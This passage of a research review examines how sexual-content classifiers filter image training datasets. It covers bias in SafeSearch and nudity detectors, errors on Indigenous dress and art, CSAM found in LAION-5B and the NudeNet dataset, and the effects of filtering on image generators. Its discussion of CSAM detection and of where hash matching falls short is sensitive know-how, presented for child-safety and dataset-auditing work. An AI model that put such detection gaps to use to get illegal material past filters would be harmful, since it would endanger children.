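Other parts of the investigation show that the search results did differ. When DW searched for the same phrase in Portuguese, the number of racy pictures fell from 41 to 9. A tendency to overrate pictures of Brazilian women would have affected both searches, so it can't explain the drop by itself. DW also checked the websites behind the pictures, first selecting sites by words in their titles and then reviewing them manually. DW chose the words partly for how often they appeared alongside pictures flagged as racy, so the check was not fully independent of SafeSearch, but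 people made the final judgment about each selected site. Of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women", 61 led to pages that objectified women, such as sites advertising brides, compared with 16 for "German women". Urman and Makhortykh (2022), in *Searching for (and Finding) Neocolonial Fantasies*, reported that Google's text results, which involve no image labels, sexualize women from the Global South and East.

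SafeSearch could still have made the gap look larger than it was. DW's staff looked at every flagged picture and concluded that the overall trend was real, but they left the false positives in the counts because removing them seemed too subjective. They also checked 352 unflagged pictures and found very few misses. This sample had fewer than two pictures per nationality, so it was too small to show whether SafeSearch missed more suggestive pictures from some countries than from others.

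*Measuring Search Engine Bias in European Women's Image Results* (Pisker, Dokic and Martinovic, 2023) searched Google for women from nine EU countries in English, Chinese and Russian. It scored the 2,700 pictures with DeepAI's nudity detector, an adaptation of Yahoo's open classifier. Spain had the highest average in all three languages, from 0.08 in Russian to 0.12 in Chinese on a scale from 0 to 1. The pictures for Spain may have shown more bare skin, or the detector may have responded to something else in them, such as beaches.

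The scores differed significantly between languages for six of the nine countries, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of different prejudices among speakers of those languages. After a standard correction for running nine tests, the differences remain significant only for Belgium, Greece, Poland and Romania. Scores in English were lower for Romania, Poland and Czechia than for Belgium, France and the Netherlands. This doesn't contradict DW's finding of many objectifying websites for Czech and Romanian women, because a site that advertises brides can illustrate its pages with fully clothed women.

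A classifier's errors can also distort dataset audits. The *SoUnD Framework* (2023), a guide to such audits, suggests using a tool like SafeSearch to measure how often different social groups appear in sexual images. If the tool wrongly flags images of one group more often than others, the dataset will appear to sexualize that group even if it does not.

### Traditional dress and Indigenous communities

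The closest thing to a country-by-country check of SafeSearch is a list of mistakes that DW's staff noticed during their review. Menegat writes in *Google image search and the portrayal of women from different countries* that SafeSearch consistently rated pictures of Namibian women as racy when their traditional clothing left their breasts uncovered. He reports similar mistakes with pictures of Pacific Islanders in grass skirts, beach volleyball players and feminist protesters.

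Whether these were errors depends on the standard. Google's definition of racy includes "skimpy or sheer clothing" and makes no exception for tradition or sport, so a grass skirt or a volleyball bikini arguably fits it. SafeSearch may have correctly applied a rule that DW's staff considered wrong for these pictures. A rule against bare breasts will remove more photos from societies where women traditionally go bare-chested, even if the classifier never makes a mistake.

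In 2024, Meta's nudity classifier removed an Instagram photo of two women in the traditional dress of the Himba, an Indigenous people of Namibia, and a human reviewer confirmed the decision. The classifier had followed Meta's rules, which banned uncovered female nipples and had no public exception for Indigenous women. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in June 2025. In *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*, the Board pointed out that Himba custom accepts this nudity and that Meta had unpublished guidelines for making exceptions for it.

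Another of the four cases in that decision looks more like a plain error. A Brazilian political party posted a picture of bare-chested women in traditional Yanomami clothing, and a classifier flagged it as possible graphic violence. The Board mentions no violence in its description of the picture. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the company's system also mistakenly removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms for nudity, although the rules allowed it. Two images are too few to show that such errors are more common for some societies, and Meta's classifiers are different from those that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell.

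### The missing test by country

A test of whether a classifier makes more errors on photos from some countries than others would start with photos from local archives and newspapers in perhaps 20 countries. Each country's set should include the same kinds of picture, such as swimwear, traditional dress, breastfeeding, religious rituals and street protests, as well as explicit and violent images. Otherwise, a country with many beach photos would seem to have a high false positive rate just because beach photos are harder to classify.

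Every image would need two reference labels, one from reviewers in several countries applying a single written standard, and one from local reviewers applying their own country's norms. The testers would then run all the images through each commercial service within a few days, to avoid a model change partway through. Differences between countries in false positive rate or recall under the common standard would show unequal error. Comparing the common and local labels would show how far norms differ.

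The test would need about 1,140 harmless images per country, or nearly 23,000 for 20 countries, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2% and 4%. An easier first step would be to use DW's verdicts on flagged pictures, which it published with its code. They would show what share of SafeSearch's racy flags DW's staff considered wrong for each nationality, but only for the 2021 model and by one newsroom's standard.

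### Nude art

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* reports tests of three open classifiers on nude art and pornography. The classifiers were a version of NudeNet that judges whole images, OpenNSFW2 (based on Yahoo's model) and Private Detector (from the dating company Bumble). The researchers used 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table shows the share that each classifier flagged.

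| Images | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art but also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. The researchers concluded that it is more permissive toward nudity in general rather than better at recognizing art.

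The first two rows are false positive rates only because the researchers assumed that all artistic nudity is safe. That is a value judgment, and the platforms that removed the 143 works evidently did not share it. If a dataset builder wanted to exclude all nudity, the same figures would measure recall, and NudeNet would have missed 65% of the censored works. The study compares kinds of art rather than countries, so it does not show whether error rates differ between societies.

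The gap between the first two rows doesn't prove that classifiers handle contemporary art worse than older art. The 143 works were in the study because platforms had already removed them, possibly using similar classifiers, and two thirds were photographs or looked like photographs. Within WikiArt, classifiers generally did worse on older works. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51% of the female nudes from before 1800 but 21% of those from 2000 onward.

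Style also affected the labels. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 works by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. The classifiers disagreed on 83 of the 143 censored works.

The researchers then trained the classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. This raised their accuracy on new images from both sources to over 95%, but they flagged about 40% of the censored works, nearly double Private Detector's original rate. A filter can therefore classify museum-style nudes accurately and still remove a lot of contemporary photography.

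A method based on CLIP did better on art. It compared each image's embedding with those of phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn", and correctly passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes. However, it caught only 82.8% of the pornography. At that rate, it would miss about 172,000 of a million pornographic images, compared with 42,000 for the original NudeNet. Like the other classifiers, the CLIP method used only the image, without a title or caption, so the pictures must contain some useful information that the others did not use. The researchers still suggest that visual information alone may not be enough to tell art from pornography.

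The study covered no commercial service, so it does not test Google's claim, reported by Robinson, that SafeSearch does not flag artistic nudity. The results are still a reason for caution, because three classifiers built for the same job wrongly flagged between 7% and 36% of ordinary museum-style nudes.

### One strict standard or several local ones?

A single strict standard reduces legal risk. *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) describes how governments restrict sexual content to protect minors and companies moderate it conservatively to avoid legal trouble and public anger. A dataset builder usually can't control where people will use the data, or whether a model trained on it will be used in a product for children. A single standard also gives the same image the same label everywhere, which makes errors easier to measure.

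Consent is another reason for caution. Meta argues that it removes nudity by default to keep out images of minors and of people who didn't consent, and it saw no sign that the Himba women had. The Oversight Board disagreed, partly because the women were looking directly into the camera. But it accepted that people who agree to a photo don't always agree to its distribution, which is also true of photos in a web crawl.

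The main argument for local standards is that a "universal" rule often reflects the norms of one region. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the big platforms' rules reflect a mostly Western, and especially American, point of view, and they recommend adapting moderation to each country. The Board judged that a complete ban on images of bare-chested Indigenous women went too far because it removes all such depictions of their daily life and political activity. A dataset filtered by the same rule would lose those pictures too.

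A strict rule can also be less consistent in practice than it looks. Meta made exceptions only after a special review, and the two posts it left up came from accounts with access to that review. Meta said in *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) that it would explore describing the exception in its public rules. Dataset filters usually have no appeals process.

It isn't obvious whether a local standard should reflect the norms of the place where the photo was taken, of the dataset builder or of the eventual user. Many web images also lack a reliable location. A national standard can harm minorities within the country, and the Board warns that governments have used "public morals" to violate the rights of vulnerable groups.

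Most current classifiers also can't switch between standards reliably. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 images under 28 written policies. For example, one policy allows the nudity of sumo wrestlers and Indigenous people, while a stricter family policy blocks both. On the main score, a model gets credit only when it changes its verdict on the same image to match the change in policy. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 and ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5, compared with 45.5 for GPT-5.4 and 50.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. A model that the researchers trained for the task scored 72.1.

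That model takes about 0.16 seconds per image, so a billion images would take about five years to process one at a time, or about 19 days on 100 machines. This means it is becoming technically possible to apply local standards to large datasets. But the benchmark's reference labels came from three AI models. Those models listed what each image showed, and fixed rules turned the lists into verdicts. If all three failed to recognize a kind of traditional dress, the benchmark would record the wrong answer as correct.

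Simply telling a model whose view to take is less promising. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of a given age, gender and ethnic group would. This raised its correlation with that group's ratings from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still far too low to replace local reviewers. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to regions, using one judge with no cultural background and others that are assigned the role of expert on places such as the Middle East. These judges rate text prompts for image generators, so the benchmark does not test how well a model can judge photographs by local norms.

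## What explicit and illegal material gets through?

Outside researchers have found signs of pornography in several large datasets that their builders had already filtered or tagged. They have also found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B and in a collection for training nudity detectors. The evidence on pornography is mostly indirect, because the researchers checked captions and web addresses more than images. The evidence on CSAM is stronger, because researchers compared images with lists of known illegal ones, and specialists then looked at many of the matches.

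### Explicit and illegal images

Pornography showing consenting adults is legal in many countries, while possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in most. A sexual-content classifier estimates only how explicit an image looks. Whether the image is legal also depends on the person's age and, for intimate pictures of adults, often on whether they agreed to publication, and the image may not show either.

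In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) used a model's NSFW scores and other measurements to help them pick out images from ImageNet by hand. Their list included pictures taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic photos from beaches. A classifier could score a secretly taken beach photo the same as a holiday snapshot, because the difference is in how someone took the photo.

### LAION-400M

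Harmless search words returned pornography from LAION-400M, a dataset of 414 million image-text pairs. Its builders had used CLIP to tag each image as UNLIKELY, UNSURE or NSFW. They described the tag as cautious, meaning that it should miss few NSFW images but wrongly flag more harmless ones, and put the share of NSFW images below 1%.

Birhane and colleagues searched for entries with terms such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address, and counted these tags among the results.

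| Word in the caption | Entries with an explicit word | UNLIKELY | UNSURE | NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 11,782 | 9,327 (79%) | 2,291 (19%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Nun | 2,761 | 1,623 (59%) | 863 (31%) | 273 (9.9%) |
| Latina | 10,658 | 4,013 (38%) | 5,724 (54%) | 918 (8.6%) |

Removing only the images tagged NSFW would have left almost 99% of these "Desi" entries in the dataset. Removing the images tagged UNSURE as well would have cut the "Desi" entries by 21% and the "Latina" entries by 62%.

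The table alone does not prove the researchers' conclusion that the tag was unreliable, because explicit text can accompany a harmless image. Website owners often write captions to attract search engines, and pornographic sites also contain logos, buttons and ordinary portraits. Birhane and colleagues found a category of harmless-looking images with offensive words in their captions. The word list also included "hot", so if the search matched parts of words, it would have counted "photo" and "hotel".

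Looking at a few hundred of the 9,327 "Desi" images tagged UNLIKELY would have been a better test. Without that check, we can't tell from the table which were explicit images that the classifier missed and which were harmless images with explicit text. Some were certainly explicit, since the researchers' own searches returned pornography and scenes of rape, but the miss rate is unknown.

### LAION-2B-en

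For its next datasets, LAION replaced the three tags with the classifier that scores each image from 0 to 1. LAION reported an accuracy of 96.1% on 3,000 hand-labeled images and recommended a threshold of 0.5, according to *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023). Birhane's team tested whether images with high scores in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, also had hateful captions. They ran 12.8 million captions through pysentimiento, an open program that estimates whether a text is hateful, targeted at a person or group, or aggressive.

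The image score correlated only weakly with the caption score. The correlation was 0.227 for hateful text, 0.215 for targeted text and 0.076 for aggressive text, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Captions were probably hateful for 6.25% of images at or above the threshold and 0.24% of those below it. But far more images fell below the threshold, so the overall rate of 0.344% implies that roughly two thirds of the probably hateful captions belonged to images the filter would have kept. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, though the pictures were inoffensive.

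These captions don't count as misses by the image classifier, which doesn't process text, but they are a reason to filter captions separately, as the researchers recommend. Pysentimiento also makes mistakes. It gave a hate score of 0.902 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many people would call a partisan claim rather than hate speech.

The audit also shows that an error rate from one dataset may not apply to another. In LAION-400M, 0.298% of captions failed the check. Applying the upper end of that estimate to LAION-2B-en gives at most 7.1 million such captions, but the estimate from the larger sample was 7.9 to 8.6 million, possibly because LAION had relaxed its rule for how well a caption must match its image.

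### How researchers found CSAM in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* by its chief technologist, David Thiel. Thiel searched LAION-5B mainly by hash matching, which compares images with a list of known illegal ones.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from an image. There are two main types:

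- **Cryptographic hashes**, such as MD5, change completely if anything in the file changes, so they match only exact copies.
- **Perceptual hashes**, such as those of Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stay similar when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. A program counts two images as a match if their hashes are close enough.

Either type lets researchers check an image without looking at it. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) explains that most US institutions are not allowed to view CSAM, even to verify a finding. Thiel's team therefore sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images.

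Thiel described the process in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second, so checking all 5.85 billion images would have taken about 37 years. The team started with the entries that seemed most likely to be illegal, using LAION's own scores and the captions. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff are allowed to view such images. The staff removed false matches and noted cases where they couldn't tell the person's age.

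The team then searched the dataset for images related to the confirmed ones and checked those with PhotoDNA too. It used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to look for CSAM not yet on any list, and sent the highest-scoring images to the Canadian center. Finally, it compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's files with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of CSAM in the US.

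The search produced 3,226 suspected images, and outside specialists confirmed 1,008. The other 2,218 may include real matches, because the Canadian center confirmed matches only "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The images came from sources including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

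### How much CSAM was there?

Thiel and LAION disagree about the total. About 30% of the web addresses that Thiel's team checked no longer worked, though the images may still have been online when developers downloaded them for training. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher than he had found, and that his gut feeling was that it was two to five times as high.

LAION (2024) took the dataset offline and compared it with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian center and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes claims of many thousands.

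But 2,236 is an upper bound only for working links to material that these organizations already knew about. LAION used cryptographic hashes, so its search would have missed new images and resized copies of known ones. Thiel's multiple is a guess, but LAION's search could not have disproved it. Many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024, however, so someone who downloaded the dataset then would have received fewer of the images.

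### The part played by LAION's scores

LAION's classifier had classified most of the CSAM found in its dataset as sexual. Thiel said most of the images scored above 0.9, and LAION reports that most matches scored above 0.99. The images stayed in the dataset because LAION's policy was to tag explicit images and remove only illegal ones.

LAION had used CLIP to find illegal images by comparing pictures with a list of keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense, such as "underage", a legal concept that an image model has not really learned. He argued that LAION could have removed all known CSAM by working with a child-safety organization while building the dataset.

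The share of CSAM that LAION's classifier catches is unknown, because Thiel's team looked first among images with high scores and so was bound to find more there. Images with low scores were less likely to be checked. LAION writes that the lowest score among the matches was 0.95, but 92 samples from Thiel in its log of the investigation have lower scores. A dataset builder who removed only images above 0.95 would have kept those 92.

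### The cleaned version of LAION-5B

In August 2024, LAION released two new versions of the dataset, both without the 2,236 links.

| Version | Further images removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | Score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text | About 65 million (1.1%) |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Score above 0.45 | About 176 million (3.0%) |

The extra removals also make it safer to publish the cleaned data. Thiel had warned that if only a few thousand links were removed, anyone could identify the illegal images by comparing the old and new versions. LAION's release hides those links among millions of others that were also removed.

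LAION only had to compare two lists, without opening any of the links, because it had computed an MD5 hash for every image in early 2023 as part of unrelated security research. Dataset builders who store only web addresses would have to download the images again to do this later, including any illegal ones.

LAION concluded that even the best available filters alone can't keep all CSAM out of a web-scale dataset, and advised other dataset builders to obtain hash lists from child-safety organizations. It also urged everyone with an old copy to switch to the new version, but can't force them to. The cleaned version is free only of the links LAION's partners knew about in July 2024.

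### CommonPool

CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the DataComp project. Before releasing it, DataComp's builders removed pairs that their NSFW classifiers flagged, one for text and one for images. They had compared the image classifier with Google's SafeSearch.

*Who's in and who's out?* used a service from the internet company Cloudflare to sort websites by topic, and could classify the sources of about 400,000 pairs. Of these, 4,104, or about 1%, came from sites in Cloudflare's NSFW category, which covers pornography and nudity but also extremism and violence. If the rest of CommonPool is similar, it contains about 130 million such pairs. The paper gives a range of 129 to 130 million, which is too narrow. Ordinary sampling error alone gives about 127 to 135 million, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the paper sampled whole websites rather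 than individual pairs.

Next, they read the captions from these sites and found 211 with sexually explicit text, equivalent to nearly 7 million in the full dataset. They did not look at any of the images, partly because five captions had words that suggested a minor.

The 211 captions show that the text filter missed explicit English, but they are much weaker evidence about the image filter. About 95% of the pairs from NSFW sites had no explicit caption, and an unknown share of the pictures may have been harmless. The researchers call their estimates a substantial lower bound because they read only English text and ignored explicit material on other sites. That is reasonable for captions, but 130 million is not a lower bound on the number of explicit images.

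DataComp also has a second filter, designed for quality rather than safety, which uses CLIP to keep the 30% of pairs whose text best matches the image. It kept 1,038 of the 4,104 pairs from NSFW sites but only 11 of the 211 with explicit captions. Those 11 would correspond to about 350,000 explicit captions in the whole collection.

The quality filter also removed more of the data linked to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions. Among pictures with a single face, it kept 25% of those that CLIP associated with women and 28% of those associated with men. The gap varied with age, which the researchers estimated using Amazon's Rekognition. Girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, but above the age of 20, men passed more often than women. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words.

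English captions had a pass rate of 48%, above the average of 30%, probably because CLIP learned mainly from English text. Websites with non-Western country domains had some of the lowest pass rates. The researchers did not test whether DataComp's NSFW filters had the same effect, so these differences can't be attributed to safety filtering.

### CSAM in a dataset for nudity detection

People who build sexual-content classifiers need explicit images to train and test them, and the image collections they use can also contain illegal material. The NudeNet dataset has more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. It became available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, in June 2019.

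In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images that the center knew or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims whom authorities had identified or knew about. Nearly 70 sexualized images showed children who were, or appeared to be, pre-pubescent, and over 130 showed older minors.

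That is about one image in every 1,000, compared with one confirmed image in 5.8 million for LAION-5B. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the center included suspected images and a wider range of material. Still, a much higher rate is unsurprising in a collection of mostly sexual images. An NSFW filter would have been useless, since it would have flagged most of the dataset.

Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, exposed the problem after he uploaded the dataset to his Google Drive without knowing what was in it. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Google suspended his accounts, and he lost access to them for months. He reported the dataset to a child-safety organization, which led to its removal.

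By then the dataset had spread widely. The Canadian center found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. In a closer review of 50, it found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Akyon and Temizel, for example, tested classifiers on the images. Researchers who only ran the classifier did not need a copy of the images, but they relied on a tool trained on them.

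The center recommends that:

- people who distribute or use training datasets take steps to keep CSAM out, for example by working with organizations that can verify images
- distributors of datasets and models give users a way to report illegal content
- research ethics boards ask where a project's images come from and require reasonable checks for CSAM and violations of children's privacy
- governments pass laws on the ethical development and use of AI.

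### How researchers collect nude images

Arya, Cintaqia and colleagues report in *(Mis)use of nude images in machine learning research* that researchers usually scrape nude images from the web or reuse an existing dataset. They point out that collecting and sharing such images without consent is a common form of sexual abuse. Their paper is a short account of ongoing work, so it doesn't give a count of datasets with images collected or shared without consent.

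*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* scraped its pornographic images from 15 Reddit forums. It used recent posts, which the classifiers were unlikely to have seen in training, to make the test fairer.

But researchers can't easily confirm the age or consent of people in forum posts. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar of Purdue University, who studies hands in abuse images to help identify offenders, told 404 Media that she would not scrape Reddit's sexual forums for this reason. Her team has law enforcement status and works in a secure facility, so it has far more legal protection than most dataset builders.

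Reusing an old dataset avoids new scraping but spreads any illegal images in it to more people. The NudeNet dataset circulated for six years before its removal.

### Why a classifier cannot certify that CSAM is absent

A sexual-content classifier flags far too many legal images to single out CSAM. In LAION-5B, about 176 million images scored above 0.45, while Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected CSAM images. Even if all 3,226 were among the flagged images, they would be only about one in 55,000.

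Removing every image that LAION's classifier flags would eliminate much of the CSAM, but an unknown amount would remain. Nobody has published the classifier's recall on CSAM, and most researchers can't legally assemble the images to measure it. A classifier designed for CSAM, like Thorn's, can flag possible CSAM that hasn't been identified before, but it also makes mistakes, and judging a teenager's age from a picture is hard even for specialists.

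Checking a sample of the remaining images wouldn't settle the question either. At a rate of 3,226 in 5.85 billion, someone would need to look at about 5.4 million random images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That search would also be illegal for most dataset builders.

Hash matching only checks whether an image is on a list. It doesn't depend on guessing anyone's age, because a specialist has usually already looked at the original image. But a new image isn't on the list until someone finds it, reports it and adds its hash. The Canadian center's search of NudeNet had this limitation, since it looked only for CSAM that the center already knew about.

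Results also depend on which hash list a builder uses. In LAION's investigation, the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes matched only 18 of the 2,236 links, less than 1%, while the Canadian center's 14 million matched 1,129. Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched 1,714, but his list came from studying this same dataset and included unconfirmed images.

Perceptual hashing catches altered copies of known images, but a loose threshold also causes false matches. In 2025, Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM in data it had gathered to train AI models. A spokesperson said the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives" (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Amazon removed the flagged material before training, so the main effect of the false positives on its own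 models was the loss of some harmless training data.

NCMEC said it could do nothing with Amazon's reports because they included almost no information about where the material came from. Amazon replied that it did not have this information. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the volume of reports also misled the public. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and many people thought Amazon's reports were about AI-generated images, but none of them were.

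Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they search their training data for CSAM too. Google and OpenAI had found and reported some, Meta would not say whether it had, and Anthropic said it had reported none. These answers don't show which company's data contains the least CSAM, because a company can report fewer images by using a shorter hash list or a stricter match threshold.

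## What does filtering do to the models trained on the data?

Filtering makes an image generator produce less nudity, but in experiments so far it has not eliminated explicit output. It can also change how a model depicts people, especially groups whose pictures the filter removes too often. Few comparisons isolate the filter's effect because training a large model both with and without the filter is expensive.

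### OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI described how it prepared the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. The company started with hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet and removed those that its own classifiers flagged as sexual or graphically violent.

To build the classifiers, staff wrote a specification for each category and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples. They then collected more labels in two ways:

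- **To reduce false positives,** they set the threshold so low that the classifier caught nearly all the violent or sexual images it could recognize, and people labeled what it flagged. Most of these images were harmless, so the labelers saw relatively few disturbing ones. This method could not find the images that the classifier still missed.
- **To reduce misses,** they trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labeled images, to find out which explicit images it tended to overlook. They searched the unlabeled data for similar pictures and had people label those too.

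OpenAI chose final thresholds that favored recall over precision, reasoning that it could always train a model on new things later but that removing something a model had already learned would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, or at least 10 million images, most of which did not violate the company's content policy.

OpenAI tested its filters by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it, though the company gave no figures. It also generated fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

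OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have wrongly flagged women more often, as Leu and colleagues later found for LAION's. OpenAI did not separate the two effects.

Captions gave a rough measure of the change. The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so "woman" became about 9% rarer relative to "man". That drop seems too small to turn a mixed set of CEO images into an almost entirely male one. The filters may have removed far more pictures of women in some settings than in others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI published no counts for the CEO images, so it is unclear how much they changed.

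### How reweighting corrected the balance

OpenAI's solution was to give more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filters had removed too often. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images from a dataset split evenly between the two. Only a third of the remaining images show dogs, so counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

Real images do not fall into two neat groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If *p* is the estimated probability that it came from the unfiltered one, then

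weight = *p* / (1 − *p*)

In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered images and a third of the filtered ones. With equal samples from both datasets, *p* is 0.6 for a dog and about 0.43 for a cat. The weights are 1.5 and 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat.

OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier so that it would learn broad categories, because a more powerful one might have learned exactly which images the filters remove.

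With the weights, the 14% drop for "woman" shrank to 1%, and the 6% drop for "man" became a 1% increase. (OpenAI's sentence swaps the two words, but it pairs each new figure with its old one.) After further training with the weights, the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples.

Reweighting can only adjust the influence of images that remain after filtering, so it can't help if a filter has removed every photo of breastfeeding. Large weights might also encourage a model to copy its training images, because giving an image more weight has the same effect as repeating it in the data. OpenAI found that the images its earlier models reproduced exactly all had many near-duplicates in the data, but it did not report whether the weights caused such copying.

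For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, such as a filter for graphic sexual content. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating women, but the card gives no figures for either. An early version of the model could still generate racy images, so OpenAI also checked prompts and generated images. When that version generated people, they were mostly white, young and female by default. This result can't be attributed to the looser filters because the model differed from GLIDE in too many other ways.

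The 2025 and 2026 developers' reports covered in the first section describe their NSFW filters too briefly to show how filtering affected the models.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, which they filtered using what they called a conservative cut-off of 0.1 on LAION's NSFW score. The card does not state how many images this removed.

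Many users objected. One, quoted by Creative Bloq, wrote that the filter "got triggered by every other classical painting" but gave no evidence. Others complained that they could no longer imitate certain artists or generate celebrities. According to Fortune (2022), those changes came from the way the new version processed text, not from the filter.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told users that the company could not let the model generate both children and pornography, because that would be disastrous. He also pointed out that people could train the model further on NSFW images themselves, as The Decoder reports.

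Stability AI released version 2.1 on December 7. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For 2.1, it trained the 2.0 model for another 55,000 steps at the old cut-off of 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at a less aggressive cut-off of 0.98.

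At 0.98, the filter removes an image only if LAION's classifier scores it as almost certainly explicit. Stability AI wrote that the new setting still removed adult content, but an explicit image with a score of 0.9 would have passed. Training at the looser setting made up only about 8% of the model's total training. If it improved the model's pictures of people, that would support OpenAI's view that developers can add missing content later.

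Stability AI also reported better anatomy and hands in version 2.1, but this is weak evidence that the strict filter had made them worse. The company changed the data, the amount of training and the filter all at once, and it published no measurements. Comparing 2.0 with version 1 doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* also introduced a new text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt. The 2.0 model card includes a warning that faces and people "may not be generated properly", but the card is based on the one for version 1 and does not attribute the problem to the filter.

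A controlled comparison would continue training 2.0 for the same number of steps at each cut-off and then have people rate the hands without knowing which model generated them. None of Stability AI's announcements describes such a test.

The strict filter also didn't make the model as safe as it could be. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) compared version 2, the filtered model, with version 1.4 on prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Version 1.4 with an added method that steers each image away from such content during generation did better than version 2 alone. Adding the method to version 2 worked best.

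### Controlled experiments on unsafe output

*No Safe Dose* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Its first author works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux image generators. The researchers trained the same model with the same settings on different versions of a dataset of 7.94 million AI-generated images. LlavaGuard had flagged 1.2% of the images as unsafe. The researchers removed all the flagged images from one version and repeated some of them in others to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%.

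Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts for unsafe content. The next table shows the share that LlavaGuard judged unsafe.

| Unsafe training images | Output from unsafe prompts | Output from harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (original data) | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering the original data cut unsafe output from unsafe prompts by about a fifth. The larger reduction emphasized in the paper, about 35%, uses the 5% dataset as the starting point. With harmless prompts, filtering made no measurable difference.

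The result held up when the researchers repeated the training. Across all prompts, an average of 21.8% of the output was unsafe in five runs on the original data, compared with 17.7% in five runs on the filtered data. The first row and first column of the results table are identical for both datasets, so a few of the figures may have been copied rather than measured separately. But there was also a gap of about four percentage points in another set of runs, which used two training seeds.

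The benefit differed by category:

| Category | Original data | Filtered data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 4.54% | 2.71% | 40% |
| Sexual content | 3.20% | 2.39% | 25% |
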